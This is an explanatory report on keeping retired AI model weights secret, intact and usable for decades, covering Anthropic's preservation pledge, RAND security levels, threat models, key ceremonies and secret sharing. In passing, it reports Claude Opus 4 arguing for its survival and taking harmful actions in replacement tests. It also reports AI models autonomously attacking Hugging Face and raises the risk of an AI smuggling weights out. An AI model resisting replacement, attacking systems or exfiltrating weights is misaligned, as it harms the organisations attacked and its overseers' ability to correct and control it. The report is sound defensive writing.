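# Securing archived AI model weights over decades

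## What a weight archive contains and who has promised to keep one

An AI model of the kind that powers ChatGPT consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Once training ends, the weights and the program together determine what the model does, so anyone who has both can run it. Someone who has only the program would have to repeat the training, at great expense, and would still end up with somewhat different weights.

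Developers often replace their models within two years of release. When a developer withdraws a model from service, it can delete the weights, publish them or keep them privately. Keeping them privately for the long term requires a weight archive, which holds copies of retired models' weights and the keys, code and records needed to use them. The files have to stay confidential and readable for several decades, which is difficult because over that time staff leave, encryption methods weaken, hardware goes out of production and companies change hands.

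### How large the files are

Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which here means its weights. A common format uses two bytes for each, so a model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB) and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Some developers use more compact formats. In *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that xAI's published model Grok-1 was a 318-gigabyte download for 314 billion parameters, or about one byte each. He also estimated that running it would take 320 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors, which cost far more than disk space.

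The finished weights are a small part of what training produces. A training run saves its state at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. Each of these checkpoints contains the current weights and usually the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight next. Adam, a widely used algorithm, needs two of these averages per weight. Training systems commonly store both averages and a high-precision copy of the weight at four bytes each, which comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for the trillion-parameter model. A hundred checkpoints would fill 1,200 TB.

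The optimizer state lets someone resume training exactly where it stopped, and the earlier checkpoints help researchers study how a model acquired an ability. Running the finished model requires neither, so an archive that exists to bring retired models back can leave both out. It does need some much smaller files: the code that defines the model's structure, the tokenizer (the table that converts text into the numbers the model takes as input), and a record of the settings the model ran with.

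### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the most explicit promise to keep such an archive in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025. The company will preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and, from that date, of all models it deploys for significant internal use. The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists. It does not cover experimental models that never reached significant use, and it does not mention training checkpoints. Anthropic will also interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and preserve the transcripts and the company's analysis along with the weights.

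Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, where the company announces retirements to customers, listed 20 retired model versions by 30 November 2026. Twelve of them were retired before the pledge, but the plain meaning of "all publicly released models" includes them. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but if each took up 2 TB, one copy of all 20 would take up 40 TB.

Anthropic gave four reasons for the policy:

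- **Safety.** In fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no others. A model that can expect its weights to survive may have less motive to resist.
- **Users.** Some people find a particular model especially useful or compelling, even after a more capable one appears.
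- **Research.** Past models still have much to teach, especially in comparison with newer ones.
- **Model welfare.** Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic called this the most speculative of the four.

The research reason is the least contested, and it is enough on its own to justify an archive. The safety and welfare reasons have drawn objections. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, holds that if people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should not have built and deployed it. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes the pledge as a precedent but doubts that it helps the models directly. It compares stored weights to DNA, arguing that a person does not survive just because her genes do, and that a stored file may do no more for whatever in a model could have interests.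 Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written for the research group Anima Labs, reports that newer Claude models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones, though she suspects an unhealthy adaptation behind the change.

The reasons also differ in what they require of an archive. Researchers and devoted users gain nothing from files that no machine can run. The safety reason depends partly on what models believe about the archive, so it could hold for a while even if the files had decayed unnoticed. A developer that takes all four reasons seriously has to keep the models runnable. Anthropic's stated hope of making past models publicly available again at some point also requires this.

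Anthropic described preservation as "a small and low-cost first step", and storing a model does require far less equipment than serving it. Keeping a model available to the public ties up expensive processors even when few people use it, and the company says that the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Serving ten old models therefore takes about ten times the equipment of serving one, while storing all ten takes 20 TB of disk per copy. For this reason Anthropic generally retires models but keeps their weights. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model as still available to paying users after its formal retirement in January 2026.

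Anthropic restated the promise that same month in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its models. The new wording loosens the commitment by allowing for "extreme cases", such as a legal order to delete the weights. It also extends the commitment by adding that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

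Anthropic's pledge of November 2025 specifies no security arrangements. The company did not state how many copies it keeps or in how many places, who can open them, what encryption protects them, how often anyone checks them, or whether an outsider may confirm that they exist. There are good reasons to withhold some details, such as the addresses of the storage sites, but a sound design does not depend on hiding the rest. Without those other details, the public cannot tell whether the archive is carefully maintained or neglected.

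### What other developers have said

OpenAI's best-known statement about keeping weights covers only GPT-4. According to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, chief executive Sam Altman said goodbye to the model in a social media post on 1 May 2025 and promised to keep its weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. He did not say for how long or mention other models. OpenAI's developer documentation defines a model as having reached "shutdown" when it no longer accepts requests through the standard interface, but the definition does not cover whether the weights are kept. The question became more pressing when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, which had a devoted following, from ChatGPT that February. In the forum post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after deprecation. OpenAI has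 made no publicly known pledge to keep the weights of all its models.

No such promise is known from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI either, although one may exist in a little-noticed document. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" and assumed that the company had been keeping its weights before it promised to. Other developers may well be doing the same, but without a commitment they can delete the files at any time without telling anyone.

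Several developers publish weights instead. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai as having published the weights of frontier models, and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba as having published those of less advanced models. Of these, xAI has come closest to regularly publishing the weights of superseded models. It released Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed Grok 3 would follow.

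Publication protects popular weights against loss quite well, since thousands of people may download them. But none of those people has a duty to keep their copies, and a little-used model could still vanish. A developer also cannot recall published weights if the model later proves dangerous. Publication may also reveal the trade secrets of a company that sells access to its models, and for that reason Mowshowitz thinks it is unreasonable to demand that Anthropic release its retired weights. A developer that wants to keep its weights and keep them secret has to rely on encryption.

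### How one model goes into storage

A retired trillion-parameter model might have 2 TB of weights, stored in 400 files of 5 GB each. An archivist first computes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The archivist then records every file and its hash in a list called a manifest. The 400 hashes take up less than 13 KB.

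The hashes alone can reveal accidental changes but not forgery, because an intruder who replaces a file can also replace its hash in the manifest. The archivist therefore uses a private key to compute a digital signature on the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits that exact text. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered manifest.

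The archivist's software then generates a random 256-bit (32-byte) data key and encrypts the weight files with it. This encryption is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The standard cipher is AES. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion trillion keys per second would need more than 10^45 years to get through half of them. Symmetric ciphers are also fast. At 1 gigabyte per second, encrypting the whole model takes about 33 minutes.

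The encrypted files are useless without the data key, so the archivist has to keep 32 bytes secret rather than 2 TB. If the data key is lost, the model is lost too. Anyone who found the data key beside the files could decrypt them, so the archivist encrypts it under a second key, the wrapping key. The encrypted data key is tiny and can be stored with every copy of the weights, while the wrapping key is kept elsewhere.

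The two layers exist because keys need replacing more often than files do. If a staff member who had access to the wrapping key leaves, the archivist can decrypt the data keys, encrypt them under a new wrapping key and destroy the old one. This operation, called re-wrapping, leaves the weight files unchanged. For 20 models it involves 640 bytes of data keys and finishes almost at once. Re-encryption, in which the archivist decrypts the weight files and encrypts them again under new data keys, would mean processing 40 TB. That would take about 11 hours per copy at 1 gigabyte per second, and the unencrypted weights would pass through a computer's memory. Re-wrapping does not protect against someone who has already obtained a data key, or who kept both the old wrapping key and an old copy of the data keys encrypted under it.

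If the data key is wrapped with a symmetric key, any machine that can add a model to the archive also holds a key that opens it. Public-key encryption avoids this by using a public key to lock and a private key to unlock. The developer's training center can then deposit new models for years with only the public key, and a thief who takes over its computers gains no access to the models already in storage. Public-key methods are too slow for terabytes of weights, so they are used to encrypt only the short data key, and AES encrypts the weights.

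The wrapping key, which decrypts the archive's data key, is usually stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. To restore the model, an authorized operator sends the wrapped data key to the HSM, which decrypts it internally and sends the data key to a server. The server decrypts the files, compares their hashes with the manifest and checks the signature. The wrapping key stays protected in the HSM throughout, but the data key and the decrypted weights are now in the server's memory, and a thief who controls the server can take them.

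### Secret, intact and usable

The archive should keep the weights secret, intact and usable. Secret means that nobody opens them without permission, intact means that every bit is the one the developer stored, and usable means that people with permission can still decrypt and run the model. A measure that serves one of these aims often works against another.

A custodian is a person or body that holds a key needed to open the archive. As an example with invented figures, suppose that over ten years each custodian has a 10% chance of losing the key and a 3% chance of letting it leak, and that these events are independent.

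| Custodians, each with a full copy of the key | Chance that every copy is lost | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.7% |

In the table, two extra custodians cut the risk of permanent loss by a factor of a hundred and nearly triple the risk of theft. The actual reduction in the risk of loss is smaller because the events are rarely independent. One fire or one flawed device can affect several custodians at once.

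Every additional storage site is another place from which someone can steal the encrypted files. A thief without the key cannot read them while the cipher remains secure, but can keep a copy and wait for the cipher to be broken.

The surest way to find out whether an archived model still runs is to run it, but each test exposes the decrypted weights in a working computer. If nobody ever decrypts the model, it is safer from thieves, though its owner may discover after 20 years that necessary software is missing.

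The three aims also make an archive hard to destroy, which matters if someone discovers a dangerous ability in a retired model. Haggstrom imagines a deployed model that turns out to be extremely capable at designing biological weapons. He argues that keeping its weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out, and he concludes that Anthropic should not have made its commitment. His argument is strongest against a promise without exceptions. The later wording in *Claude's Constitution* allows deletion in extreme cases, although its only example is a legal requirement. Encryption makes deletion quick, because destroying every copy of the data key, wrapped or not, leaves all the encrypted files unreadable wherever they are. But the developer has to find every copy of the key, including any backup that a custodian put in a safe in case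 the others were lost.

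## Deciding which threats the archive must withstand

A threat model is a short document that states what an organization is protecting, from whom, for how long, and how much risk it will accept. Most threat models for AI weights cover models in daily use, which customers query and employees work on. Hardly anyone uses an archived model, so many of the usual attacks don't apply, but attackers have decades to attempt the others.

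### RAND's attackers and security levels

The most widely used framework comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote for the research organization RAND (2024). It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach and copy weights, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

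The team then asked experts how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends the scheme to developers' technical know-how.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | A storage measure the level adds |
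|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypt the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Keep weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Use a few centrally managed locations and dedicated machines |
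| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolate the storage and limit its output rate in hardware |
| SL5 | Top states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Disconnect the storage network completely |

The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

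RAND limited the study to theft, so a developer could meet every requirement and still lose its archive to a fire or a forgotten password. One SL5 measure makes loss more likely, because it forbids any alternative way of recovering a key. If the key to a model in service is lost, the developer can make a new encrypted copy from the running one, but an archived model cannot be recovered once its only key is lost.

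### Which measures suit an archive

Some attacks work only on a running model. In distillation, an attacker sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Nobody can query a model that is switched off, so an archive doesn't need the defenses that RAND recommends against such attacks, including query limits and input and output filters. The developer will need them again if it restarts the model for outside users.

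The storage measures do apply, and they are easier to carry out in an archive. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company could cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, since its researchers need the weights for their work. An archive can manage with fewer people.

Limits on the output rate make it hard to steal a whole model but do little to protect the data key that decrypts it. Over a link that carries 1 megabit per second, a thief would need 185 days to copy a 2 TB model, and someone would probably notice, but copying the 32-byte key would take less than a millisecond. Similarly, many experts think that stray radio signals and power fluctuations carry too little information to leak a whole model, but RAND warns that they can leak a key. The keys therefore need stricter protection than the encrypted files.

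RAND also lists unguarded extra copies as a danger. A thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million people. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure test environment. A retired model may have similar leftovers, such as training checkpoints or a researcher's temporary copy. Before sealing the archive, the developer should find and delete these leftovers from its servers, cloud accounts and backup systems.

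### How well developers protect weights now

Lisa Thiergart, a security engineer who co-leads a task force trying to make SL5 achievable, estimated in *Security* (2025) that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers broadly at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. None of these estimates comes from a published audit, but they agree that a capable state could probably steal current models.

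SL5 has come closer since RAND called it unachievable in 2024. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), aimed at 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, and inside it "weight enclaves" with physically limited bandwidth. Two authorized people must approve critical operations involving the protected models, and each developer defines which operations are critical. In August 2026, RAND concluded in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* that developers could already build SL5 facilities for running finished models if they accepted fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access.

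Those restrictions would severely hamper a research laboratory but hardly affect an archive, so a developer at SL3 can protect its retired models better than its current ones. Taking the archive offline is not enough to reach SL5, though, because RAND's version of that level also requires eight independent layers of security, formally verified hardware and the kind of protection that governments give to top-secret material.

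### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the chance of theft in any one year is p, the chance of at least one theft in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

A yearly risk of about 1%, which a company might accept in next year's budget, can become a one-in-four chance over an archive's 30-year life. To keep the 30-year risk below 1%, the yearly risk must be below about 1 in 3,000.

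Nobody can measure such a risk for a single archive. Having detected no intrusions is weak evidence of security, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The formula is still useful for comparing designs if its assumptions, that the risk is constant and independent from year to year, are roughly right.

The risk is unlikely to stay constant. Nevo expects AI tools to help both attackers and defenders but thinks attackers will adopt them faster, because defenders have to evaluate and approve new tools first. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an incident that suggests the risk is changing quickly. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own AI models had carried it out.

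If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years, the 30-year total is 27%, about the same as for a constant 1%. Roughly half of that risk falls in the last five years. The yearly risk could also fall, because thieves may lose interest in an outdated model. If it starts at 1% and halves every five years, the total is 9%. A developer should calculate both cases and revise its estimate every year, since a design that is adequate at retirement may not be adequate 20 years later.

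The risks in different years are also correlated, because an intruder who gets in this year may still be there next year, and a flaw in the archive's design persists until someone fixes it.

### Attackers who take their time

*Long-Term Threats to Secure Archives* (Storer, Greenan and Miller, 2006) examines what changes when an attacker has decades. Intrusion detectors often compare network activity with known attack patterns, so someone who makes one tiny change every few months may never be detected this way.

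Secret sharing can split a secret into five shares so that any three recover it but two reveal nothing. An attacker who steals one share, and a second ten years later, still knows nothing about the secret but needs only one more share to recover it. If the staff who dealt with the first theft have left and nobody recorded it, the second looks like an isolated and harmless incident. An archive therefore needs a permanent log of every suspected compromise and someone to read it.

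The cryptographers Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung formalized this kind of attacker as a mobile adversary. The adversary can control at most a fixed number of sites at once, but it can leave one and break into another, and may eventually have broken into them all. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) applies this model to archives and discusses the standard defense, which is to renew the shares. The custodians jointly compute five new shares of the same secret and destroy the old ones. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so the thief has to start again.

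Suppose a developer splits its wrapping key this way and each custodian has a 1% chance per year of losing a share to the same thief. Without renewal, the thief has a 26% chance of holding any given share after 30 years and an 11.5% chance of holding at least three. If the custodians renew the shares every year, he has to steal three within one year, and the chance of that is about 0.001% per year, or 0.03% over 30 years. Smith and colleagues warn that renewal is burdensome for an archive that splits all its data into shares, because every custodian has to send something to every other. The burden is negligible for a 32-byte key.

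The 0.03% risk that remained after renewal depends on the thefts being independent. If all five custodians use the same model of device, a single flaw could expose every share at once. A 0.1% yearly chance of such a flaw adds a 3% risk over 30 years, a hundred times as much. Buying the devices from different suppliers may therefore reduce the risk more than adding a sixth custodian.

### What the owner can forget

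An archive can also fail without any attacker. Custodians lose keys and, as Storer and colleagues point out, people forget where they put things they seldom need. A central index of storage locations solves that problem, but a thief could use it to find the weights. If each custodian keeps a separate list instead, a thief who steals one learns less, but the archive depends on more people's memories. For a few dozen models, an encrypted index with copies at several sites is a reasonable compromise.

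The people who know what the files mean also leave or die. Storer and colleagues quote the computer scientist Danny Hillis on what happened when MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab shut down its old PDP-10 computer. The staff had nowhere to put the files except magnetic tapes, which later became unreadable. Without any attack, the lab lost what Hillis called the world's first text editor and the first vision and language programs.

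Successors must also be able to prove their authority. In Storer and colleagues' example, a man stores his will in an encrypted archive, and decades later his next of kin establish their legal right to read it. That right is useless unless the system can give them the key without his help. A developer's future archivists will likewise need to prove their authority and get the keys without help from today's staff.

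### Weighing theft against permanent loss

A developer cannot minimize both risks at once, so it has to decide which of the two irreversible outcomes would be worse. Thiergart lists the main harms of theft: the company loses expensive intellectual property, the thief can strip out the model's safety training, and nobody controls who uses the model or for what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights may also reveal some of the techniques the developer used to create or improve them. If the model has interests of its own, theft could harm it as well, because anyone with the files could run any number of copies of it or retrain it into something else, and the developer could not stop them.

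Permanent loss defeats the research, user and welfare reasons for keeping the model, and it breaks any promise to preserve it.

The dangers of misuse and commercial damage shrink as other developers publish better models, because a criminal can then download something more useful for free. The harm of loss does not shrink in the same way, and historians may value a model more once few of its generation survive. Theft is therefore probably the worse outcome for a recently retired frontier model, but loss is probably worse once free models have long surpassed it. At that point the developer can accept the added risk of theft that comes with more copies and custodians.

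There are two exceptions. A model with a dangerous ability that no published model has should stay under the strictest protection however old it is. Possible harm to the model itself also does not fade with age, and it may grow as cheaper computers let more people run a stolen copy. A developer that takes model welfare seriously therefore has a reason to guard even obsolete weights against theft.

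### Offline and online storage

An online copy is stored on a running machine that other computers can reach, while an offline copy is stored on disconnected disks or tapes. Smith and colleagues consider offline media more secure because remote attackers have fewer ways to reach them. Online storage allows software to check the files every day and repair damage from another copy, but an intruder who gains control of that software may be able to delete all the online copies in an afternoon.

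An air-gapped computer falls between the two, because it runs but has no connection to outside networks. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malware that crossed such gaps on USB devices over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that tests on classified networks found unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. A disk on a shelf runs no software, so malware on it can do nothing until someone plugs it in.

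Offline copies can decay without anyone noticing, and they are easy to carry. Fifty models of 2 TB each fit on five 20 TB drives, which would go into a small bag. To read the weights, a thief would still need the keys or a way to break the cipher.

For an archive of this size, offline storage is the better choice. Five drives in parallel, each running at 250 megabytes per second, can read all 100 TB in about 22 hours, so staff can check every copy once or twice a year on an air-gapped computer. Daily checks would add little. The archives that Smith and colleagues discuss hold tens or hundreds of petabytes and take months to read, so the choice is much harder for their operators.

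### A sample threat model for 50 retired models

The developer in this example and its risk limits are invented. The developer set its limit on the risk of loss per model. If it had accepted a 1% chance of losing each model over 30 years, it would have had a 39% chance of losing at least one of its 50 models, assuming independent losses. With the stricter limit of 0.1%, that chance falls to about 5%.

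| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| What to protect | 50 models (100 TB per copy), their data keys (1,600 bytes in all), the wrapping key, and the code, settings, manifests and storage index |
| Period | 30 years from each model's retirement, with a review every year |
| High-risk group | Ten models that are more capable than any published model or have a dangerous ability |
| Attackers to stop | Criminals and insiders (SL3) for all 50 models; ordinary state operations (SL4) for the high-risk ten; for every model, a mobile adversary who attacks one site at a time |
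| Attackers it may not stop | A state's top-priority operation; a government that seizes a site on its own territory |
| Accidents to survive | Fire at one site, decayed media, a lost key share, a forgotten location, the departure of every current employee |
| Threats left out | Distillation and other attacks through queries, unless a model returns to service |
| Limit on theft | 3% over 30 years for the archive as a whole, or about 0.1% per year |
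| Limit on loss | 0.1% over 30 years for each model |
| Main measures | Offline encrypted copies at three sites in two countries; five custodians, any three of whom can recover the wrapping key; yearly renewal of shares; devices from different suppliers; a permanent log of compromises |
| Assumptions to check | No stray copies remain; the cipher is still secure; no single person, supplier or flaw can expose three shares |
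| Reasons for an early review | A stolen or missing share, a weakened cipher, a jump in attackers' abilities, a planned sale of the company, or a published model that overtakes one of the high-risk ten |

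## Holding the decryption keys while staff come and go

An archive meant to last 30 years will outlast most of its first custodians. The best public record of how quickly such people leave comes from the internet's domain name system. IANA, part of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps the key that signs the root zone, the system's top-level directory. Since 2010, 21 outside volunteers at a time have helped protect that key, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them all. By November 2026 there had been 19 departures, or about 5.5% of the seats per year, and only four of the original 21 remained.

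A custodian can leave without causing harm if they hand over a working share of the key. The danger is losing several shares before anyone replaces them.

### The stages of a key's life

The standard US guidance on managing keys is Special Publication 800-57 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version, Revision 5, dates from 2020, and Revision 6 is still a draft. That draft, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), describes five states that a key can pass through.

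| State | Meaning | What happens in a weight archive |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | The key exists, but nobody may use it yet | Custodians receive and test their shares |
| Active | Authorized people may encrypt or decrypt with it | New models go in, and authorized staff can take old ones out |
| Suspended | Use stops for a while, for example during an investigation | Staff look into a report of a missing share |
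| Compromised | Someone else may have learned the key | Staff re-wrap the data keys under a new wrapping key |
| Destroyed | No copy remains | Staff have finished re-wrapping, or the developer has deleted the models |

Staff should log every change in a key's state. They also need an inventory that identifies each key and lists its owner, algorithm and purpose, but doesn't contain the key itself.

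Barker and Barker allow an organization to archive a wrapping key for as long as it has data keys to unwrap, and they suggest making the archive copy as early as the day the key becomes active. However, they rule out archiving a private signing key. A thief could use a stolen copy to forge signatures, and the owner doesn't need a backup because a lost signing key can be replaced. A developer should therefore back up its wrapping key from the start. For the key that signs its manifests, it should archive only the public half, which is enough to check old signatures.

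The comparison with ICANN is limited because the root key is a signing key, which IANA could replace if it lost every copy. A developer that lost every copy of its wrapping key could no longer decrypt its archived models.

Storer, Greenan and colleagues (2007) warn in *POTSHARDS* about archives that add a new layer of encryption over the old one whenever a cipher ages. Each file accumulates a long history of keys, and a problem with any one of them can make the file unreadable. An archive that re-wraps its data keys needs only the current wrapping key.

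### Creating the key before witnesses

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which several people create or use a key together in front of witnesses. IANA normally holds one every three months, in California or Virginia, and broadcasts it online. According to a volunteer's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), one safe holds a laptop and two HSMs, and another holds deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the HSMs. Each volunteer has the key to one box.

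Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), any three of a site's seven "crypto officers" can activate its hardware security modules (HSMs). A separate group of seven holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them must cooperate to recover it. Nobody in either group may belong to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. All the smart cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in the policy, so nobody can lock the others out by forgetting it. Because the PIN is public, security depends on the safes and the people in the room.

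A developer could create its wrapping key in a similar way:

1. Write a script, and appoint an operator, seven custodians and two witnesses from outside the archive team.
2. In a room without network connections, check the seals and serial numbers of two new HSMs.
3. Generate the wrapping key in the first HSM and split it into seven shares, any three of which recover it.
4. Have three custodians restore the key to the second HSM and decrypt a test file. Repeat with other groups until every share has worked once.
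5. Seal each share in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, and have everyone present sign the record.
6. Move the second HSM to another site, and have the custodians take their shares to separate places.
7. Activate the key only after every share and device has arrived safely.

The most important step is backing up a new key before encrypting a model with it, because without backups the model would be permanently lost if the device holding the key broke. IANA likewise does not put a new root key into service until copies have reached both of its sites, and it treats the key as compromised if it loses track of a copy on the way.

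### Keeping the key in HSMs

NIST grades hardware security modules (HSMs) and similar devices from Level 1 to Level 4. A Level 3 device must detect and respond to tampering, and keys may enter or leave it only if they are encrypted, sent over a trusted channel, or split into parts. A Level 4 device must also erase its keys as soon as someone penetrates its case. A faulty sensor may also trigger erasure, so no HSM should hold the only copy of a key.

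Manufacturers eventually stop making and supporting each model of hardware security module (HSM). Since March 2024, IANA's policy has covered two makes side by side, one that stores encrypted keys on smart cards and one that copies them to special backup HSMs. A backup in one maker's format may be useless once that maker's devices are gone, so a developer should start moving to new HSMs while at least two old ones still work. Staff create a new wrapping key in the new devices, use it to re-wrap the data keys that the old wrapping key protected, and test every data key before they destroy anything. The custodians' shares should be in an openly documented format that any computer can read.

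The equipment around the HSMs ages too. In February 2020 technicians at IANA's California site were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer had discontinued them, but one old lock failed before they could replace it. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), staff found the fault on 11 February, the day before a ceremony. The organizers expected to drill the safe open in a few hours, but it took two days, The Register (2020) reported. Three volunteers, exactly the minimum, were able to stay, and the ceremony went ahead on the evening of 15 February.

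IANA could have moved the ceremony to Virginia, where it keeps a complete replica of the site. It also prepares signatures well in advance, so the delay did not interrupt its service. An archive rarely needs its key urgently, so it can tolerate a longer delay. It should still have a second site with its own HSM.

### Cloud key services

Cloud providers will also store keys in HSMs that they run, which saves a small developer the cost of its own equipment. But if the only wrapping key is in one cloud account, an unpaid bill, a dispute with the provider or a hijacked administrator's login can make every model unreadable, including copies stored elsewhere.

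Barker and Barker describe three arrangements that give the customer more control. With "bring your own key", the customer generates the key in its own HSM and sends the provider a copy. Closing the account is then harmless, provided the customer keeps the original. With "double key encryption", decrypting the data requires both the customer's key and the provider's. This makes theft harder, but losing either key makes the data unrecoverable. With "hold your own key", the customer keeps the key from the provider and uploads only encrypted data. This arrangement suits an archive best, because the provider has no need to read the weights.

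### How Shamir's scheme splits a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve of degree k − 1.

To split a secret s so that any k shares recover it, a computer picks a prime number p larger than s and k − 1 random numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. It then forms the polynomial

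f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

A small example of a 3-of-5 scheme uses the secret 12, the prime 31 and the random numbers 5 and 9, so that f(x) = 12 + 5x + 9x² (mod 31). Custodian 3's share is 12 + 15 + 81 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 31. The shares for custodians 1 to 5 are 26, 27, 15, 21 and 14.

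If custodians 2 and 5 disappear, the other three can recover the secret by multiplying each of their shares by a factor and adding the results. The factor for custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) over the numbers j of the other custodians present. It is 3/2 × 4/3 = 2 for custodian 1, −2 for custodian 3, and 1 for custodian 4. The sum is 2 × 26 − 2 × 15 + 21 = 43, and the secret is the remainder after dividing by 31, which is 12.

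Without custodian 4, the other two know only that the secret is 22 plus a missing share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, and so could the secret. No amount of computing power can narrow the possibilities, whereas a future codebreaker might defeat a cipher.

Each share of a 32-byte key is about as long as the key and fits on a line of paper. The method would also work on the weights, but each share of a 2 TB model would take up 2 TB.

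Shamir's scheme does not detect errors. If custodian 4 misreads 21 as 20, the calculation gives the wrong secret, 11, without warning. At the ceremony, staff should record a hash of every share on a signed list so they can later check each share separately.

Shares also need durable storage. Barker and Barker warn that flash drives can lose data after a long time without power and that smart cards have a limited lifetime. A custodian can keep one copy of a share on a smart card and another on paper in the same safe.

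### Renewing the shares

Custodians can renew their shares without assembling the secret, using a method called proactive secret sharing. Each custodian picks a random polynomial that has the same degree as the original and equals 0 at x = 0, then sends every other custodian its value at that person's number. Each custodian then adds the values they received, and their own polynomial's value at their own number, to their old share. These polynomials add 0 at x = 0, so the secret stays the same.

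In the example, suppose the five random polynomials add up to 6x + 2x² (mod 31).

| Custodian | Old share | Addition | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 | 1 |

Custodians 1, 3 and 4 now get 2 × 3 − 2 × 20 + 15 = −19, and adding 31 gives 12 again. A thief who stole shares 1 and 3 before the renewal and share 4 after it gets 2 × 26 − 2 × 15 + 15 = 37, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 31, instead of the correct 12.

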